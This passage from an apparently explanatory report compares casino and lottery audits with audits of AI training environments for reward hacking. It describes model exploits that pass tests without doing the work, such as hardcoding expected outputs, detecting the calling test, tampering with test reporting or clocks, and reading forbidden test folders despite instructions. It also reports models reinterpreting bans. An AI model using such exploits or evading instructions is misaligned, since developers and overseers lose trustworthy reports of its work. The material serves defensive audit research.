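| Player reaches the losing limit | 50.625% | −$500,000 | −$400,000 |
| Average | | −$6,250 | +$44,375 |

The rebate reduces the player's losses by a fifth and doesn't change the wins. With these limits, it would give the player the advantage at any house edge below about 2.2%, and the edge in the example is only 0.25%.

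The advantage depends on stopping early. The player's expected loss before the rebate grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the rebate depends mostly on the size of the swings, which grow only with the square root of that number. If the casino settled up after a fixed number of bets instead, the player would have an advantage for up to about 1,270 bets and a disadvantage after that. A casino that expected Johnson to play for long could have thought the rebate was affordable.

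(Johnson was almost certainly lucky as well. At $44,375 a visit, it would take about 340 visits to win $15 million, although his real bets and rules were more complicated than these.)

Testing the blackjack game alone could not have revealed this problem. The house edge was still 0.25%, and the player had an edge only when the game was combined with the rebate and the right to leave. GLI's draft provides for operational audits once a year, or as often as the regulator specifies, but an operator could introduce and withdraw several promotions between audits.

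Developers also combine rewards from different sources. Suppose a verifier gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 1 point for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. A guess with a 40% chance of being right is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model does better to decline. Now suppose another part of the training program halves all penalties, perhaps to make training more stable. The same guess is now worth 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 points, and training will encourage it. The verifier still scores every answer correctly, so an auditor needs to examine the total reward the model receives.

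### An inspector who altered machines

In the early 1990s, Ron Harris's job at the Nevada Gaming Control Board was to find flaws in casino game software. He altered his testing unit so that it secretly rewrote the program chips of the machines he was inspecting. The machines then paid a jackpot in response to a particular pattern of play. Between 1993 and 1995, Harris and an accomplice stole thousands of dollars from Las Vegas casinos this way.

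Harris later wrote a program to predict the numbers a keno game's generator would select. The scheme failed after an accomplice tried to collect a large keno prize in Atlantic City, and Harris served two years in prison.

The original approval of the slot machines may have been sound, because Harris's inspection introduced the fault. To catch it, someone else would have had to compare the chips with the approved program after he finished, using equipment he did not control.

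The keno scheme was a different kind of failure, because Harris only needed to understand the generator. The cryptographic rules for new generators would make that knowledge much less useful, but no design requirement can protect a generator from someone who can replace the program.

A developer who lets an auditor edit an environment takes a similar risk, although an honest mistake is more likely than theft. An auditor might turn off a check to see how the verifier behaves and forget to turn it back on. The approved version would then differ from the one that goes into training.

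### Code that the outside reviewers never received

Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which provides equipment and services to dozens of American lotteries. He wrote software for its random number generators and, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*, reviewed security for games in nearly three dozen states. He said he got the idea from an accountant, who teased him that he could set the winning numbers because he had written the software. He tried it during a slow period.

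The generator was supposed to take its seed from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation in the surrounding air. Forgrave describes in *The man who cracked the lottery* how Tipton's extra code checked the date and time of the draw. On three dates a year, the program used a predictable seed instead if the draw was on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. For a Hot Lotto draw in December 2010, this reduced nearly 11 million possible combinations to a few hundred. Tipton could work these out in advance, and he had a ticket for the $16.5 million jackpot.

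The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes the best physical evidence. Wisconsin's lottery had kept three of the association's old generators in storage, and a consultant, Herb Delahanty, analysed them with the security firm SeNet International. He found that four of the about 314 draws of the state's Megabucks game between December 2007 and December 2010 had met Tipton's conditions. When he recreated those conditions on the original machines, they produced the same winning numbers as the four real draws. One set had won $783,257.72 after tax for Robert Rhodes, a close friend of Tipton's.

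Statistical tests had little chance of catching this because the generator worked normally except on Tipton's dates. Even millions of test draws would have looked random unless the laboratory happened to set the clock to one of those dates.

A reviewer who read the code could have done much better. Investigators showed part of it in only 21 lines of plain-language notation, and Forgrave reports that Tipton hadn't hidden it. A random-number program has no obvious reason to check whether it is the 147th day of the year, so a careful reviewer would probably have asked about that check.

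However, the outside reviewers apparently never received that code. The association submitted the code of new machines for external verification before the Wisconsin lottery used them. Delahanty compared the file on the Wisconsin machines with the original that would have gone to the verifiers and found that they differed. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* also reports, citing court documents, that the unauthorised code was added after a lottery security firm had reviewed the generator and verified it as legitimate.

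How Tipton made the switch is less certain. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's complaint, Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described to him compiling the program in front of a video camera while an external auditor watched online. Rhodes said Tipton still managed to insert his own version of the file, with exactly the same size and checksum as the legitimate one.

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing the file usually changes the number, but with some checksums it is easy to alter a file deliberately and still get the same number. If the checksum were just the sum of the numbers in a file, 3, 5, 2 and 4, 4, 2 would both give 10. Cryptographic fingerprints are designed to make a deliberate match practically impossible. It is unclear from the complaint which kind the auditor used, and Rhodes may have misremembered the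 details or repeated an exaggeration.

Tipton may have had a second opportunity. A technician at the Wisconsin lottery said Tipton had helped update the generators' software in late 2007, before Rhodes's win. Verifying the original program would not have covered a file added in a later update.

The prize claim exposed Tipton. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay the Hot Lotto jackpot to an anonymous claimant, and the state opened an investigation. In 2014 former colleagues recognised Tipton's voice in a video of the man who had bought the ticket. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors argued that he had used a flash drive to install software that later deleted itself. The jury convicted him, but a few months later the Wisconsin machines showed that this theory was wrong. Iowa's highest court overturned the conviction, and Tipton pleaded guilty in a wider case in 2017.

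The judge sentenced Tipton to up to 25 years, and he left prison on parole in 2022. His scheme is one of the clearest cases of cheating among the exploits described so far because he changed how the lottery selected its numbers. According to Reader's Digest, the judge said Tipton seemed to see it as exploiting a hole in the system, rather like counting cards, though card counters don't change how the cards are drawn.

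Even a completely independent outside laboratory can fail in this situation, because an insider controls which files it sees. The association lacked effective checks on its own staff. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that a 2015 audit documented a lack of security protocols and oversight there. The Iowa Lottery's head of security recommended suspending four games immediately. The lottery's chief executive refused after the audit's author told him of potential vulnerabilities but no evidence that anyone was exploiting them. By then the association had fired Tipton, and his machines were out of service. The lottery eventually stopped using generators that the association had built.

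An audit of a training environment can fail in the same way if a developer changes the verifier after the auditor has approved it. Even an innocent update to a software package the verifier relies on could reopen a gap the auditor had closed. Comparing the fingerprint of the environment in use with that of the approved version would catch both kinds of change, provided that someone other than the person who made the change does the comparison.

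## What can be proved about a reward function

A matching fingerprint shows that the environment in use is the one the auditor approved, but the approved reward function may have been wrong. A laboratory can check a slot game's payout rule by calculating its return. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for reward functions in general, but researchers have proved that one kind of bonus is harmless and have worked out when improving an imperfect score can make the real result worse.

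### Bonuses that cancel

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which leaves a model with little guidance along the way. Developers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) include a 1998 example of shaping that went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding program for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

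The slides explain a paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state, or situation, the model is in before a step, and s' is the state after it. The potential Φ is a number the designer gives each state, usually as a rough estimate of how promising it is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The designer adds F to the original reward at every step, so the model gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward by moving back to a state with a lower one.

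Suppose a rider can go around a loop of three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. Each step around the loop costs one point, and from C the rider can leave for a goal worth 100 points. The table compares a simple bonus of 3 points for each step in the right direction with a potential-based bonus, for γ = 1. (The example is a smaller version of one in Klassen's slides.)

| Step | Original reward | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
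|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, every lap earns 3 points overall, so the rider always gains by putting off the goal for another lap. With the potential-based bonus, a lap still costs 3 points, as it did originally, and the best plan is to go straight to the goal. (With γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every run ends eventually, so strictly speaking each step needs a small chance of ending the run by accident.)

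The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers, because the rider gains each place's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. It also holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the three bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. The second and third come later, so we multiply them by 0.9 and 0.81, and the total is again zero. Potentials work much like height, in that a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this connection with potentials in physics.

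### What the shaping theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that the shaped reward and the original reward have the same best policies. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this is because the bonuses add the same constant to every policy's total from a given starting state. Even a badly chosen potential therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this and uses an AI model that interprets images to supply the potentials.

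A ceiling on advantage play would need a result like this, which covers every way of playing. An auditor can also check it largely by reading the code, without predicting what the model will do.

The code must meet some conditions, though. Every ending should have a potential of zero. If the designer gave a dead end a potential of 200, the rider would prefer it to the goal. The blackjack rebate described earlier arguably has a similar effect, because it adds money at some endings and not at others. The designer may revise the potentials during training, but each step must use the potential current on departure and the one current on arrival. Bahrpeyma warns that some programs store steps and reuse them later with a mixture of old and new potentials, which breaks the cancellation.

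Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other form of addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes read too much into this. Other bonuses can be safe if the designer knows more about the task or restricts the bonus in other ways, such as by subtracting every bonus in full before the run ends.

Many bonuses in current use have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and notes that these rewards carry no guarantee because they are not in potential form. A bonus given at every step can encourage a model to delay finishing. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the model takes.

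A correct potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but training might never find that policy. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering the model away from productive states.

The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If that reward gives a full score to the two-line sorting program that returns an empty list, so does the shaped reward. An auditor who confirms that the bonuses cancel has shown only that they add no new flaw.

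### When a better score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the case in which the reward itself is wrong. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that would capture what the designer wants the true reward. The two are hackable if some pair of policies π and π' exists for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

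where J₁ is a policy's expected total under one reward and J₂ its expected total under the other. In words, the proxy ranks one policy higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided each room is either certain to be cleaned or certain not to be. Any two policies with different proxy scores then differ by at least one point, and the uncounted kitchen is worth only one point, so it can cancel that difference but can't reverse it.

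That argument fails once the robot can act at random, as these two invented policies show:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy now gives a higher score to the policy that does less than half as much cleaning. Chance can make the difference in proxy score arbitrarily small, so the kitchen can outweigh it.

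Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, giving every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. For any other pair of rewards, a policy that can be adjusted slightly in any direction can be changed to raise one sum and lower the other. Doubling the true reward or adding a potential-based bonus produces an equivalent reward, but leaving out a room does not.

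The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. This matters for language models, which normally choose their words partly at random.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward and any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the reward nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem. If the list contains only two policies, any non-trivial proxy must prefer one of them, so it either ranks them the same way as a non-trivial true reward or reverses that ranking. The corrected theorem excludes this case and others like it.

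The result also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the proxy a developer has already written is suitable.

A guarantee about two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a repaired reward is unhackable relative to the policy that maximises it and a reference policy. The maximising policy therefore cannot score higher than the reference policy while actually being worse. The guarantee does not cover how the repaired reward ranks other policies.

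### How much the impossibility result matters

A pair of rewards can be hackable even if training never leads to the hack. In the cleaning example, training on the proxy would push the robot to clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is better than either policy in the table. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It even counts a pair as hackable when a policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although training would be very unlikely to produce such a policy.

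*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and proposes a different definition of reward hacking, which separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. By contrast, a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimising a compressed version of the goal. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues proves something weaker, that misranked policies exist. It doesn't prove that a particular training run will move from the better policy to the worse one.

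*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how strongly a developer can safely optimize a proxy reward after training, for example by generating many answers and keeping the one that scores highest. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction only once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best selection strength, but finding it still requires some measurement of the true reward.

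*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to errors in a simulated environment. Even if the reward is right, a simulation that is slightly wrong about what happens after each action will generally rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. The paper also proves a limit on how large the disagreement can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and no probability in the simulation is off by more than 0.001. If training looks about ten steps ahead (γ = 0.9), one policy can't beat another by more than about 0.09 points in the simulation and lose to it by more than 0.09 in reality, out of a possible 10. At 100 steps (γ = 0.99), the limit is about 9 points out of 100. The guarantee is much weaker for long tasks, and it requires the developer to know how inaccurate the simulation is.

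*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) contains the result most relevant to auditing. It analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier, an automatic check, accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. In an invented example, the verifier at first accepts 50% of a model's answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 42%. If the verifier had instead accepted 80%, with 30% of those wrong, 56% of all answers would have been correct. More wrong answers can therefore be accepted even while the model is improving at the task.

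Moya and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether some accepted answers are wrong, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and model parameter. Two versions of the same training run could differ in that all the accepted answers are right in one and some are wrong in the other. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. An alarm based on that record would therefore go off just as often when there were no wrong answers to detect. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

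The proof allows any standard of correctness consistent with the verifier's verdicts. A programmer who reads the two-line program knows what sorting means, which is information the proof leaves out. Moya and colleagues add such information by auditing some of the accepted answers and labeling them right or wrong. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on the audits reversed the decline.

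### Why enumeration works for a slot game

A laboratory calculating an RTP doesn't face this difficulty. On most slot machines the player chooses little besides the bet, and even in video poker a program can try every way to play a hand. Persistent state adds more cases, but on many machines a computer can still check them all.

An answer to a coding task that is just 200 characters long could be any of more than 10³⁹⁵ possible texts, using only the 95 printable characters on an ordinary keyboard. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about people and AI systems that exchange messages until they agree on how good the possible outcomes are. Even with unlimited computing power, the number of messages Nayebi's general method needs grows in proportion to the number of possible task states, which often grows exponentially with input length. This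 is an upper limit for one method, and Nayebi identifies conditions that make agreement easier.

Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, however, because mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, a sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that definition, someone could prove a program correct for every possible list.

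The bigger difference is that a slot game's payout rule defines the correct payment. If the prize table gives 1,000 credits for three sevens, then 1,000 credits is correct, and the laboratory needs no other standard. The rule isn't a proxy when the laboratory is calculating how much the game returns. Even for a slot game, though, a regulator can't use enumeration to find out whether a player has found a function the designer never intended.

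Mathematical proof is a middle case, because there are endless possible proofs but the theorem is written down exactly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks them mechanically. A proof that passes could still prove the wrong statement if someone translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly. The paper also uses potential-based shaping to guide how it rewards partial progress, but claims no formal guarantee from it, because the ideal potential would require knowing how promising each unfinished proof is.

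Nobody has written down an exact goal for a request such as "make this report clearer", so even a computer that could score every possible report would have nothing to compare the scores with. Skalse and colleagues argue that the problem extends to tasks that seem narrow. A cleaning robot's owner also wants it not to break the furniture or frighten the cat. If the reward for cleaning is a proxy for everything the owner cares about, the proxy and the owner's full goal will always be a hackable pair.

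They therefore recommend testing a trained policy before deployment instead of trusting the reward it learned from. Such a test, like the audits Moya and colleagues propose, depends on someone being able to recognise good work.

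## Adversarial audits of training environments

An auditor who can't check every possible answer to a task can still search for bad answers that pass. Before training starts, the auditor has an AI model attack the environment by looking for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. One success proves that the environment is exploitable, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because another attacker might have succeeded.

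Most published audits cover coding tasks, many of them taken from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each GitHub task consists of a program, an "issue" (a bug report or feature request) and hidden tests, usually taken from the change that originally resolved the issue. The model submits a patch, or set of edits, and earns the reward if the edited program passes the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections of such tasks admit a task after checking only that the reference solution passes and the original program fails. This check doesn't limit the reward for bad work, just as a payout floor doesn't limit how much a game can pay out.

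### Attacker, verifier and reference solution

In an adversarial audit, an attacker model generates answers meant to pass without solving the task, and the verifier scores them as it would in training. The auditor then compares each passing answer with the reference solution, because the attacker sometimes solves the task instead.

The auditor runs a program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results. Comparing their text is not enough, because a program that sorts numbers by an unusual method may be correct yet share hardly a line with the reference.

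In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied this procedure to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI had screened with human experts. The attacker received the issue, the tests that a correct patch must newly pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labeled as the fix it must not submit. It could propose up to three patches per task. For each task with a passing patch that didn't copy the reference solution, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan called a task "hackable" if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference solution on at least one input.

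The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced 127 patches. Twenty-five of them passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches matched the reference solution almost character for character, which left 11 hackable tasks. One exploit checked whether either of two particular tests was calling it and behaved correctly only then. Another returned the exact text that a test expected, whatever the input.

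Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the excerpt from the reference solution. The table shows the share of the 49 tasks that met each condition. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

| Condition | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some patch passes the tests | 28.6% | 65.3% | 49.0% |
| A passing patch behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% | 57.8% | 32.0% |
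| The difference appears on an input stated in the issue | 8.2% | 21.8% | 10.2% |

The bottom row is the strictest, because a patch can reasonably differ from the reference solution where the issue leaves details open. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found genuine hacks on 16.3% of the tasks. The exploit rate for the same attack therefore ranges from 8.2% to 28.6%, depending on what counts as an exploit.

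Without the excerpt, the attacker often returned the reference solution unprompted, in 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%), compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could see what to avoid. The attacker described one of these patches as a "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the correct fix may be the shortest patch that passes. The attacker may also have remembered the fix from training. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recite the fixes for two of the tasks in Rajan's sample.

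Rajan also tested whether ordinary models do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions, models solved the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises without cheating, because tasks that an attacker can pass at all are usually tasks that models can also solve legitimately. After adjusting for this and combining the three runs, Rajan found a smaller effect that random choice would produce only 1.4% of the time.

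### How the result depends on the attacker

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the share of hackable tasks, even though the tests were the same. Each of the three runs with Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks, but together they hacked 35. Rajan therefore recommends that auditors name the attacker and report repeated runs.

An audit result is relative to the attacker, much as an RTP is relative to the assumed player. (The gambling comparisons in this section are interpretations.)

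The attacker's information matters as much as its skill. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on 1,968 terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing commands into a computer. Three leading models were given only the task instructions and asked to pass without doing the work. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some attackers installed empty packages with the right names, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer.

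Zhong and colleagues used a language model to separate exploits from honest solutions, and it classed a quarter of the passing attempts as honest. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

Counts of exploitable tasks differ between papers. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which describes the released data, lists 331 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report 409 out of 1,860. All three papers report 3,632 successful exploits. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, Zhong and colleagues count 13 exploitable tasks and Zeng and colleagues count 47. The benchmarks overlap, so the counts probably differ because the researchers handled duplicate tasks differently.

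An attacker that can read the whole benchmark finds far more flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that has a coding model study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a working exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task.

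Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Some leave the answers within the model's reach, and others let the submitted text influence the language model judging it. The most damaging flaws were in infrastructure that all the tasks shared. SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in the same container as the submitted patch and accepts the reported results without verifying them. A patch that adds a certain configuration file can therefore change the reported result of every test. Adding that file is reward tampering, as defined earlier, whereas writing a patch that handles only the tested inputs is reward gaming.

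BenchJack's assumptions look pessimistic because a model in training usually can't read the verifier, but the model gets many more attempts than an auditor. If one attempt in a thousand finds a certain flaw, an audit with three attempts would miss it 99.7% of the time, while a training run with 10,000 attempts would find it about ten times and reward it each time. An auditor can partly make up for having fewer attempts by reading the code, as gaming laboratories do.

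Attackers miss some flaws because they don't think to test for them. Rajan looked for such flaws in 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference solution's outputs, for instance by scaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. An attacker given an hour per task had beaten none of the 61 scientific tasks it finished, which included four of the five tasks with these faulty verifiers.

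### Wrong answers in training data

An attack shows what an environment permits. To find out what models had learned from in practice, Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Although this is not reinforcement learning, the tests still determined which behaviour the model learned.

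Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference solutions. On a case described in the issue, 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer. A language model classified 60 of the 169 as wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and left the other 18 unresolved. A second model, which was not shown those verdicts, classified 56 of the 60 as wrong, along with another 32. The estimated share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

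One wrong fix recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table it had written. Corriveau exploited the same kind of weakness in Montreal, where the keno game kept repeating its numbers. Another wrong fix removed security checks from a service that issues login credentials. A model that imitates such examples could learn that these shortcuts are acceptable, although Rajan did not measure the effect on training.

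The rate was lower in two other public collections. Rajan's reviewers judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong in data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in a collection released by NVIDIA.

No person labelled any of the training data cases, and Claude models wrote all the test inputs and reviews. The 873 patches came from 12 of the 123 available repositories (collections of code for particular programs), and Rajan did not choose those 12 at random. The attack study covered only two of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches but none of the patches behind the 57.8% figure.

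Other estimates of wrong passes vary widely. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading systems. *TestJack* (2026) refuted 7.6% of passing runs on the same benchmark, but 43.5% on the newer DeepSWE. Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE as wrong, or 0.9%. The studies used different models and runs, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different answer on a stated requirement and three model reviews judged it wrong. Until auditors agree on such rules, a single percentage is weak evidence of how clean a dataset is.

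### Repairing the verifier

A repair can fail by leaving the exploit open or by rejecting correct work. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits from the first attack. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of those tests had trivial faults, such as a wrong import path, and one required the opposite of the program's documented behaviour.

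Asking another model whether a repair worked did not help much. In one run, the judging model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on the exploits, only one repair worked. Rajan also found that a later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits, so several repair runs had targeted the wrong patches. The program raised no error. Comparing digital fingerprints, as Nevada's laboratories do with game software, would have caught the mix-up.

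Repairs worked much better once Rajan required each new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. A wider search of the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B had brought the number of wrong patches to 324, and this method produced a working test for 290 of them.

Zhong and colleagues automated the whole process with three roles. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task without exploits to check that correct work still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

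One of their experiments shows why the solver matters. In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics processors, and the verifier measures the speed. One known exploit interferes with the clock, so any program appears infinitely fast. The loop reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. To save money, however, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not use the standard function for submitting such programs, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function. As a result, the final verifier rejected every honest attempt along with every attack. A further repair let 92% to 98% of honest attempts pass, depending on the model, and the attacks still failed.

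On 77 terminal tasks, where a model acted as the solver, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

Zeng and colleagues improved on this by first moving the verifier into a separate container, which receives only the files it needs to grade. They then ran the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, and let it read the verifier's code. Finally, they had stronger models attack the result. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 terminal tasks, the success rates per attempt were:

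| Type of attempt | Original | Verifier separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without seeing the verifier | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Both 12.1% and 63.1% are correct results for the same verifiers, so reporting only one would mislead readers. The 12.1% figure is the better guide to how a model that sees only its instructions would behave. The 63.1% figure indicates what a model might learn to do over a long training run, or what might happen if the verifier's code leaked.

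Separating the verifier accounted for more than half of the improvement against attackers who couldn't read the verifier. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a benchmark's basic design limits what repairs can achieve. After one round of patches, BenchJack's original exploits almost always failed, but a fresh search often found new ones. The exploitable share fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds reduced the share to below 10%, including two where it reached zero.

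Some tasks can't be repaired. One terminal task asks the model to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the test container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Even careful repair can leave many tasks exploitable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cut SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from 731 tasks to 642. According to Rajan, the maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks. Rajan's attacker then hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks, in one case with a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried.

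The loops also combine jobs that gaming regulators keep separate. A private laboratory in Nevada may not suggest how to design a product, so it never judges its own design. Zeng and colleagues used the same model as hacker, fixer and solver in their terminal experiments, but they tested the final verifiers with other models, which restores some independence.

### Planting exploits on purpose

In all these audits, someone has to decide whether a passing answer is wrong. Roth and colleagues avoided this judgment in the text games described earlier by planting the weaknesses themselves. They call an environment "hack-verifiable" if its designer has defined a set of exploits and a program can determine whether the model used one from its actions.

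*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 terminal tasks. It placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder with a note explaining their purpose, and the operating system recorded every access. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid any unintended way of solving the task reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero.

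Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8% of tasks) than with no warning (47.7%). When told not to read that particular folder, it still did so in 16.3% of tasks. GLM-5.2, given the same instruction, ran the programs in the folder instead, reasoning that the ban covered only reading them.

The record shows that a model opened a file, but not why. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, then said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The method also misses any exploit that nobody planted, so its rates are lower limits. It measures how readily a model exploits a flaw, whereas the other audits measure flaws in the environment itself.

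Results from one kind of exploit may not carry over to another. Of four models tested for several exploits, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but was the least likely to cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

### Tests that reject correct work

A verifier can also be too strict, like a slot machine that fails to pay for a winning combination. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue the model was asked to fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

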